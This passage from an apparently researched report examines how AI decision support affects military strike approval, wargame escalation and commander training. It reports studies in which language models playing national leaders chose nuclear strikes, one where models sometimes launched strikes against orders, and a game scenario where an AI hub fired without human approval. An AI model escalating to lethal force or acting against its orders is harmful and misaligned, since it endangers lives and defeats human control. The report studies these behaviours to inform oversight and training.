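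The deadlines in these experiments also differ from the one a strike approver would face. The face-matching participants had two seconds to look and unlimited time to answer. An approver with 86 seconds for a strike mainly loses the chance to check information that isn't on the screen. To study that loss, an experimenter could give reviewers realistic target folders, plant a wrong target in one of every 50, and compare reviewers who have 86 seconds per folder with those who have 14 minutes and a working telephone. The Air Force's DASH trials used military operators under time pressure, but their published results compare plans and don't show how often an operator accepted a bad one.

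### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets are years away from approving a strike, but *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were aged 36 to 55, and future generals and admirals will come from their ranks. Each officer read nine invented scenarios in which the Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in each system. The scenarios varied in features such as the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, and in how many civilians died.

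Civilian casualties affected officers' trust in AI the most. The highest level of casualties lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the lowest level. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

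The survey shows that the officers' stated standards are demanding, but not that they would apply them when judging an actual recommendation. Each scenario told them how many civilians the system had killed, whereas a commander deciding on a strike has only an estimate, which may come from the same software. An officer can sincerely distrust a system that kills 200 civilians and still approve its faulty recommendation when the screen shows an estimate of two civilian deaths. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

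It is also unclear whether real stakes would make people rely on AI advice more or less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Laboratory experiments cannot put lives at risk, but armed forces could hide test cases among real targets, as airport security services do with images of weapons in luggage scans. They would need a reliable way to prevent strikes on test cases.

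Fatigue would be easier to study, though the West Point survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, was too short to test it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a decision he made twenty hours into a firefight in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised the attack, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He had no AI, and thinks that software able to flag contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. Fatigue may increase a reviewer's need for such help while reducing their ability to judge it. An experimenter could measure this by planting the same errors in the first and eleventh hours of a twelve-hour shift.

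### From identifying a target to weighing lives

Experimenters can measure whether AI advice changes people's judgements of proportionality in attack, but not whether it makes those judgements worse, because there are no correct answers to score them against. They can score tasks such as identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, where each case has a correct answer.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this kind of decision. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians, and the options that spared more soldiers had a lower total death toll.

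After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original choice. The robot and the human adviser had almost the same influence. After the first recommendation, 49 per cent of the cadets advised by the robot changed their choice, compared with 48 per cent of those advised by the person.

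The study by Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they had to answer twice. The dilemma also differs from the legal rule, since the law never lets a commander choose to sacrifice civilians to lower the total number of deaths, and the dilemma included neither an attack on a military objective nor a military advantage to weigh. Still, the study suggests that judgements about how many civilian lives to risk can be less stable than the identification of an aircraft. The cadets received no new facts between their choices, only a different recommendation.

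A closer test would give officers who approve strikes a case like the warehouse, with the same intelligence about the drones and the clinic. One group would see a software estimate of six civilian casualties, another would see an estimate of 18, and a third would have to write down their own estimate before seeing any number. Officers would have either 86 seconds or an hour to decide. Researchers could then compare how many in each group approved the attack, asked for a smaller bomb or waited for the clinic to close. If the decisions of the groups seeing six and 18 differed much less with an hour than with 86 seconds, that would be direct evidence that proportionality judgements need time.

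## What wargames, simulations and a real crisis show about escalation

In a wargame an opponent reacts, so researchers can watch a threat or a mistake grow into a wider conflict. They can't see this in an advice experiment, which ends when an officer makes a choice. Wargame players are usually people acting as governments or commanders, but researchers now also run games in which language models play national leaders.

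### People playing governments

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study by the American research organisation RAND, drew on one wargame about a conventional conflict. Players chose how much their autonomous weapons could do without them. They used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the weapons then led to unintended escalation. The two results may be connected, because a commander who lets weapons fire by themselves shows determination but also gives up the pause in which someone might notice that the opponent is backing down. Wong and colleagues thought machines would be especially bad at recognising attempts to de-escalate. They called their work exploratory, and a single game can show how a crisis might escalate but not how often that would happen.

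CSIS ran a more controlled test in early 2023. Its 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led an invented state called Green, which had promised to defend a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how advanced Purple's AI was. Over three rounds, Purple followed a script regardless of what the players did, striking the ally's bases and then Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

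The groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. Both mixed diplomacy with other measures, and the group that knew less about Purple's AI made more diplomatic approaches to learn more about it. Some players worried that an automated warning system might mistake their extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but they expected direct contact between leaders to reduce that risk.

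With 29 players, the test could easily have missed a real effect. If 4 of 14 players in one group and 8 of 15 in the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The game also tested the effect of what players knew about a rival's AI, and gave neither group less time to decide.

*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an Atlantic article reposted by Reader Supported News, describes one of the games of Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The game, devised in 2018, simulates a fast nuclear crisis. Groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played it 115 times. In many runs, players who feared losing contact with their nuclear forces wanted algorithms to decide when to retaliate.

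The journalist Joshua Keating took part in a more recent Hoover game in autumn 2025 and described it for Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). The players, congressional-style staffers and China specialists, acted as senior Chinese military leaders during a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. The hub had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later in the scenario, the hub malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of those on board, and the two countries came close to war.

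The organisers scripted the malfunction, so it can't show how often such a system would fail. The game also didn't test whether an officer would have caught the mistake, because the system fired without human approval. The players' own choices are better evidence. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The contrast with the 2018 game is consistent with the theory that leaders who doubt they could retaliate are more tempted to automate, though the two games also differed in many other ways.

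### Language models as national leaders

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

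The models chose from 30 actions, described only in words. Payne gave each action a hidden score: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Eight actions, from a symbolic concession to surrender, had negative scores.

At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose a concession, and the models returned to their starting positions in only about 7 per cent of their moves. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, but a random mechanism that Payne had included to simulate accidents turned them into all-out attacks. The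 opponent could not know that these were accidents.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The deadline made a large difference to one model.

| Average score of actions chosen | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
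| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Against other models, it lost every open-ended game and won three-quarters of the games with a deadline.

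This is weak evidence about fast decisions, because the deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking. GPT-5.2 followed the same assessment and prediction steps on its last turn as on its first. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones. In one, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and the other side faced annihilation. In another, losing meant the end of the regime, and "all options must be considered". The open-ended games concerned wavering allies and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

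The scoring also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much more escalatory it was, and a large enough lead ended the game. If one leader ordered a conventional offensive and the other a nuclear strike, the one who ordered the nuclear strike gained territory. Both sides lost forces in the fighting, but a leader who made concessions would usually have lost territory to the opponent. The scoring may therefore explain why no leader made concessions.

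### How far the results depend on the question

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same behaviour but did not find it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after that side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

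League and Dawson suggest that goals may explain escalation better than any built-in disposition of the models. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

A single decision can be just as sensitive to wording. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move of a board game, 30 times for each version of the question. In the prompt, the model advised a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win and whose opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack in every English run, even when its side was certain to win without one. In the same winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

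Touchent's results also show that more deliberation does not guarantee restraint. When an added instruction told Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent, though the instruction may have changed more than the amount of reasoning. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 per cent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar finding from a 2025 study of 12 models, in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders.

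The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

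These rates look far lower than Payne's, but Payne counted whole games rather than single decisions. A game of 16 turns between two players contains 32 decisions. If each had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 46 per cent of games would include at least one. The decisions are not actually independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, and the scenarios also differed. Still, a model that rarely chooses a nuclear strike when asked a single question may choose one at some point in a long crisis.

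The benchmark also shows that a single run is weak evidence of what a model will recommend. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An official who was advised to threaten nuclear war might have received different advice by asking again.

Researchers have seldom compared models with people in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did so with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the older models tested broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious flaw if models are to stand in for human leaders.

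### Less time, a nearer defeat or a machine in charge

These studies changed different conditions, though they are often cited together as evidence that AI speeds up escalation. RAND's players used weapons that were both fast and autonomous, so the game can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of losing human control. Payne varied how many turns the models had before they lost, and CSIS varied how much players knew about a rival's software. None compared people who had minutes to decide with people who had hours.

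Approaching defeat can push people towards nuclear weapons too. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 games in which people played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese teams feared that defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade them. GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline therefore resembles something people do, and need not come from machine reasoning or haste.

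James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist whom Keating interviewed, shares Horowitz's worry about a very fast defeat. He imagines China facing one over Taiwan if the United States uses AI much better than China does. Cancian's games support the link between looming defeat and pressure to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't test whether that pressure is greater when defeat comes in two days instead of two weeks.

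AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a reply to Payne's study, argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, and that the greater danger is that people will choose war amid arms racing, miscalculation and events moving at machine speed. If so, a game between two language models tests the less likely danger. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly worry about leaders being overwhelmed by information. Models might still influence these leaders through the options they recommend, but researchers would have to show people the recommendations to measure that influence.

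### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

An Indian officer later acknowledged that India had used an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 per cent. The system combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of intelligence, including past movements and signal patterns, according to a commentary by the researcher Saima Afzal in Asia Times. Nazir and Imtiaz infer in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that about one strike in 17 could have been wrong. That would follow only if the 94 per cent figure was the share of targets chosen correctly and nobody caught the errors before a strike. The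 figure might instead describe how well the system located equipment or recognised its type.

There is much less evidence on decision times. Afzal argues that the system shortened the time between detecting a target and attacking it, which left less room for political judgement. In another article, for Foreign Policy In Focus, Afzal writes that rapid detection sped up alerts in at least one phase of the crisis, while command structures and political oversight remained intact. Neither article gives a time in minutes or hours, or a comparison with an earlier crisis.

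The timing does not suggest that AI hurried the decision to start fighting. India struck 15 days after the Pahalgam attack, compared with 12 days after the Pulwama bombing in 2019. Software may well have sped up individual strikes once the fighting began, but investigators would need records of when sensors detected each target, when the software recommended it and when someone approved the attack to establish that.

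AI also affected what people believed was happening. Nazir and Imtiaz describe AI-generated audio in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. The audio spread online after Indian strikes on 10 May, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. Keating reports that misinformation pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions, but neither account links a government's decision to a particular fake. Still, a government that has ten minutes to react and needs an hour to check a recording may have to act as though the alert were real.

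Afzal attributes the end of the crisis to restraint, private contacts and outside mediation. The governments disagree about the mediation. President Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire and Pakistan thanked the United States, while India said the two armies' heads of operations had agreed on it by telephone. In each account, people had time to talk. The crisis shows that two nuclear powers can use AI in combat and still stop fighting, although it can't show how close they came to not stopping.

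### How to test the effect of speed

A game's designers choose its crisis, so the results don't show how likely that crisis is. If players used nuclear weapons in three of ten games that began with a false warning, the risk of a real nuclear war would still depend on how often such warnings reach leaders in a crisis. Players also know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait. Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that analysts should not reuse combat games to study deterrence, because military and political questions require different information.

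A better test of speed would give every team the same crisis, the same risk of defeat and identically worded advice. Organisers would randomly assign each team 15 minutes or two hours per move. They would tell half the teams at each speed that the advice came from software, and the other half that it came from human analysts. Every team would also receive a report of an incoming attack, with enough detail for a careful reader to recognise it as a false alarm.

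If the hurried teams attacked more often regardless of adviser, lack of time would be the likely cause. If teams that believed the advice came from software attacked more often at both speeds, their trust in the software would be the more likely cause. If only hurried teams advised by software attacked more often, that would point to the combination, which is what critics of AI-enabled speed fear most. To have a good chance of detecting an increase in attacks from 20 to 40 per cent, the organisers would need about 80 teams at each speed, and more to study the combination reliably. This would be a large undertaking, but feasible for a programme that has already run one game 115 times.

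Language models could make wargames easier to prepare. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using AI to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. Researchers could run thousands of simulated crises and give human teams the ones in which a small change in timing made the most difference. They would have to repeat each simulation many times and vary its wording, since a change of language alone can stop a model from launching.

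## How commanders can be trained to understand fast AI systems

Rewording a question can change a language model's advice, but a commander who doesn't know this has no reason to try a second wording. Reviewers at Central Command had a similar gap in their knowledge if they thought Maven's recommendation of the Minab school confirmed the database entry it was based on. Training could close gaps like these, and many governments have promised to provide it.

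The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls for training everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, including analysts and the commanders who approve strikes. The training should ensure that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

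The Declaration also asks personnel to exercise "appropriate care" but doesn't define it. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, notes that the phrase is not a law-of-war term, although a US directive on autonomous weapons uses it. In West's reading, care means making a conscious decision about a particular system in a particular situation. The commander must have trained on the system and understand what it does, the target and its surroundings, and the law. West adds that the law forbids commanders to rely on a system unless they are confident that its use will comply with it. On this view, a commander who never learned how a system fails would struggle to justify using it, even if it usually works well.

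International support for the Declaration has weakened. Work on it stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. A summit in Spain in February 2026 produced another non-binding document that calls for training, but the United States and China did not join, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. Soon afterwards, RSIS (2026) counted 40 states supporting it, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document. Armed forces can train their officers without an international agreement, and some have started.

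### What a commander has to know

Software often attaches a confidence score, such as 92 per cent, to an identification. The score may describe how closely a building in a picture resembles known drone depots, rather than the chance that drones are inside today. Scores can also be too high. A staff can check this by collecting 100 past identifications with scores near 90 per cent and counting how many were right. If only 70 were, commanders should treat a score of 90 per cent as 70 per cent.

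Commanders also need to know where the developers tested the system, partly because its flags are less reliable where targets are rarer. A model might recognise 90 per cent of depots and wrongly flag 10 per cent of other buildings. In a test with 500 depots and 500 other buildings, 90 per cent of its flags are right. In a town with 50 depots among 1,000 buildings, it flags 45 depots and 95 other buildings, so only 32 per cent of its flags are right.

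*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical paper, warns that a usually reliable system may be confidently wrong when it is given a case unlike its training data. For example, a model that learned to recognise depots in a desert may give a snow-covered furniture store a high score as a depot. Commanders can't detect this error from the score alone, so they need to know that the training pictures had no snow in them.

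A commander should know at least two dates for any recommendation: when the software produced it and when a sensor last observed the target. A list generated this morning may depend on a photograph from last spring, and a screen that shows only the list's date makes old information look new. The commander should also know which mistakes the system tends to make, such as overlooking depots or mistaking shops for depots, and what its harm estimate leaves out.

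A commander doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a neural network to do any of this. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that even developers often can't trace how an opaque system reached a result. They would train users' practical judgement and teach them enough about what the system does to use it responsibly. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters but miss a reason not to attack them. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource, which implies that commanders should learn to save their attention for doubtful cases. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test a course based on it.

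### Teaching in the classroom

West Point teaches all its cadets, including those studying English or politics, the basics of working with AI. Kahn and colleagues report that the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". In an experiment, its cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did, but the results couldn't show that their training was the reason.

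*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller US Navy programme that measured what its students had learned. The programme ran two six-week robotics courses, in 2024 and 2025, with 13 trainees each. Six modules on AI taught the trainees to notice when a system was failing, find problems in its data and test its results. They practised on simulated systems and then applied the lessons to a naval problem.

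Bogart and colleagues first tested general AI knowledge with questions such as which research field belongs to AI. Scores did not reflect the training, and neither the original test nor a revised version broadly predicted how well people did practical tasks. A set of naval scenarios worked better, and scores on them correlated strongly with performance on some of the other tasks. In one scenario, a model predicts landing-gear failures, but engineers' reports describe many faults only as a "mechanical issue". The trainee has to recognise that inconsistent labels will make it hard for the model to learn.

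This result is worth following up but is not firm, because there were so few trainees and only five people in the comparison group. AI specialists wrote the scenarios without help from naval experts. The course left out its module on decision support and uncertainty, which a targeting officer would probably need most. Still, an army that tests its officers on definitions could certify people who would not notice an outdated photograph.

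### Practising with a system that fails

Warning people that a system can fail prepares them much less than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training.

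During the 100-minute test, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure what the second had learned beforehand. It is much better for a targeting cell to experience that first failure in an exercise.

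The practice didn't help students catch a different kind of mistake, a false diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74 per cent of the students followed it, in almost equal shares from both groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49 per cent. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the reverse. People who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid raised no alarm.

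A later experiment with 45 people left a week between training and test. Those who had practised with missed faults were still very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test.

Targeting staff face both false diagnoses and missed alarms. Maven makes a false diagnosis when it misidentifies a school as a naval building and recommends it as a target. Since Central Command's changes, the software can also flag inconsistent intelligence, and reviewers may come to assume that a target without a flag is sound. They could then miss an old entry that the software failed to flag. Trainees therefore need to practise with both wrong nominations and missing flags.

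*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment is compatible with this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, because 18 per cent of the students who had practised still missed the first silent failure. Training could still be worthwhile if it lowers the error rate, but a force shouldn't rely on it alone.

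Professional experience also protects only partly against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

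Teaching reviewers to ask for evidence can backfire if they don't read it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71 per cent of questions correctly alone and 83 per cent with a language model's help. When the advice carried a supporting citation, they adopted correct recommendations more often (77 per cent, against 34 per cent without a citation) but resisted wrong ones less often (35 per cent against 92). An instructor could attach a genuine but irrelevant intelligence report to a target nomination and see which trainees open it.

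### Answering for checks and studying past strikes

West wants units to have procedures for reporting, investigating and punishing unlawful uses of AI, and to correct such failures consistently in training. To correct them, instructors need to know what a trainee checked. The spacecraft simulator recorded every reading the students opened, and targeting software could similarly record which images a reviewer looked at. If an officer approved a strike on a school, an instructor could then show that the officer hadn't opened the recent photograph in the folder.

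A record of what someone opened doesn't show whether they understood it. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to disprove it. Reviewers who know that someone counts their clicks may open every image without studying any of them. If they expect punishment only for approving bad targets, they may also start to reject good ones. An instructor would learn more by asking reviewers to write one sentence on why each image supports or weakens the target nomination.

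Proportionality judgments have no answer key. Dorsey proposes exercises in which officers compare the expected and actual civilian harm from past strikes, reasoning from similar cases instead of fixed casualty limits. Dorsey would also include the accounts of civilians who lived through the strikes. In one such exercise, trainees might receive the original folder for a strike and write down their own estimate and reasons before learning that planners had expected six casualties and investigators had found 19. They would then have to identify what the folder had left out.

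Hindsight can mislead commanders who study past strikes, because a careful estimate of civilian harm can be wrong through bad luck. An underestimate caused by an unseen bus turning into the street as the bomb fell teaches a different lesson from one caused by using a night-time population figure for a noon strike. Sets of cases are safer to learn from than single cases, because bad luck is unlikely to explain a large underestimate across 20 strikes, unless someone chose those strikes because they went badly.

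Dorsey doesn't test whether these exercises improve later decisions. The exercises also depend on honest records of the results. For example, a course based on US Africa Command's public count of two civilian casualties in Somalia would make officers too confident in their estimates.

### A simulated proportionality assessment

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) suggests simulating how an operator and an AI system learn from each other, partly to explore the effects of new training. In the paper's scenario, the operator and the AI have an hour to assess whether a cyberattack is proportionate. The attack would disable a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft could get through, but it could also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

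The model tracks six quantities: the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the operator's trust, the authority delegated to the AI and the operator's mental workload. An equation sets how quickly each one changes. For the AI's authority, with the weights used in the scenario, it is:

rate of change = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

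At the start, trust is 0.40, shared awareness 0.25 and uncertainty 0.35. The rate is therefore 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, and the AI gains authority. For the first half hour, the human and the AI learn from each other and the proportionality score stays slightly positive. Then trust collapses, the AI loses authority and the score turns negative. The score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour (about 26 minutes), and Maathuis and Cools conclude that the force would have to delay, cancel or re-plan the attack.

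No operator took part in this, and Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and weights, so the 44 per cent follows from their assumptions and is not evidence about how people behave. They consider the model useful partly because it withdraws the AI's authority under uncertainty, as military doctrine would expect, but they wrote the equation to do that.

The model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, which has the odd effect that an attack loses value when the operator takes back control. In law, the advantage of disabling an air-defence network doesn't depend on who analysed it, and the share of an hour for which an attack looked proportionate isn't part of the legal test.

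The model could still make a good classroom exercise if trainees looked for such assumptions themselves. They might notice that, with uncertainty at 0.35, the equation can't reduce the AI's authority while trust is above zero and shared awareness is at least 0.25. For authority to fall, trust would have to become negative, which is hard to interpret, awareness would have to drop below that level, or another rule would have to take over. Officers who have traced a precise-looking score back to a few chosen weights may be more willing to question other scores.

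### An exercise with an old photograph

An instructor could build an exercise around a possible strike on a warehouse. The software identifies the building as a drone depot with 92 per cent confidence, recommends a strike at noon and estimates six civilian casualties at the clinic across the road. The trainee may approve the strike, reject it or ask questions, and the instructor provides only the information the trainee asks for.

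| Question | Instructor's answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| What does the 92 per cent measure? | How closely the building resembled known depots in a photograph | The score doesn't show whether drones are there now |
| When did a sensor last observe the building? | 150 days ago, although someone renewed the database entry yesterday | The trainee should ask for a new image and ignore the entry's recent date |
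| Does any other source support the nomination? | Only a report whose writer used the same photograph | There is one piece of evidence, not two |
| Where did the developers test the model? | On isolated depots in open country | Ordinary warehouses in a town may cause more false identifications |
| What does the estimate of six leave out? | Exploding warheads and today's vaccination day | The staff need a new estimate before anyone weighs the harm |
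| What would waiting until night cost? | Nothing suggests that the drones are about to move | A strike at noon is hard to justify |

The photograph's age matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 92 per cent was a fair estimate of the chance that the warehouse held drones when it was photographed, and that the enemy abandons 10 per cent of its depots each month. After five months, the chance that the warehouse is still a drone depot is 0.92 × 0.9⁵, or about 54 per cent.

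The trainee can now send a surveillance drone to look for fresh tyre tracks. If such tracks appear at 80 per cent of active depots and 20 per cent of other warehouses, finding them raises the chance that the warehouse is an active depot to 83 per cent. Finding none lowers it to 23 per cent, and the trainee should take the warehouse off the list unless better evidence turns up.

Fresh tracks would affect both sides of the proportionality assessment, so they would not settle it. If the building probably holds warheads, destroying it brings a greater military advantage, but a strike is also more likely to set off a second explosion beside the clinic. A trainee who sees the tracks and immediately approves the noon strike has overlooked the added risk to the clinic.

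The instructor can then change one fact and run the exercise again. This time the enemy is loading the drones onto trucks and will leave in 20 minutes. The trainee can no longer wait until night, but a surveillance drone already overhead could check the building in five minutes while a planner looks for a smaller bomb. The trainee should drop the checks there is no longer time for and keep the others. A trainee who skips all of them because the target is urgent, or who insists on waiting for the clinic to close, has learned the wrong lesson.

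### What a course can't fix

Training can't enable an approver with 86 seconds per strike to get answers to six questions, but it can help them recognise which nominations need more time. That is useful only if the command allows them to hold a target back. West describes military training as a progression from individual skill to small-unit exercises under stress and then to simulated battles. The later stages should test the command as well as the approvers. If approvers delay 30 doubtful targets out of 1,000 and a senior officer reprimands them for missing the day's total, they will probably delay fewer the next day.

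Skills also fade when people don't use them. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* discusses whether AI assistance speeds up this loss without users noticing, and cites research in which people with automated help checked information less often. A reviewer who only confirms the software's identifications may gradually lose the ability to make them alone. Staff could keep practising by assessing some folders before seeing any recommendation, and the results would show whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

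According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been reliable for a long time, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Testing commanders on a quiet morning soon after the course would therefore overestimate how well they catch errors.

Systems may also change faster than courses do. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Central Command made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, which presumably made parts of earlier training out of date. The Declaration asks states to make sure updates don't weaken critical safety features, but an update that leaves those features intact can still change the mistakes users need to look for.

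West draws on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who calls for "dynamic diligence" from units that use autonomous weapons: continuous monitoring, regular tests, reviews after operations, and limits on how long and how widely a system operates. For a decision support system, a staff could run each new version on the same 1,000 old cases before using it. If the old version wrongly nominated 30 shops as targets and the new one wrongly nominates ten schools, the new version makes two-thirds fewer errors, but reviewers trained on the old one will be looking for shops. The spacecraft experiments suggest that warning reviewers about the schools won't be enough and they will need to practise with the new mistakes.

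## What counts as human judgement in a fast decision, and what rules require

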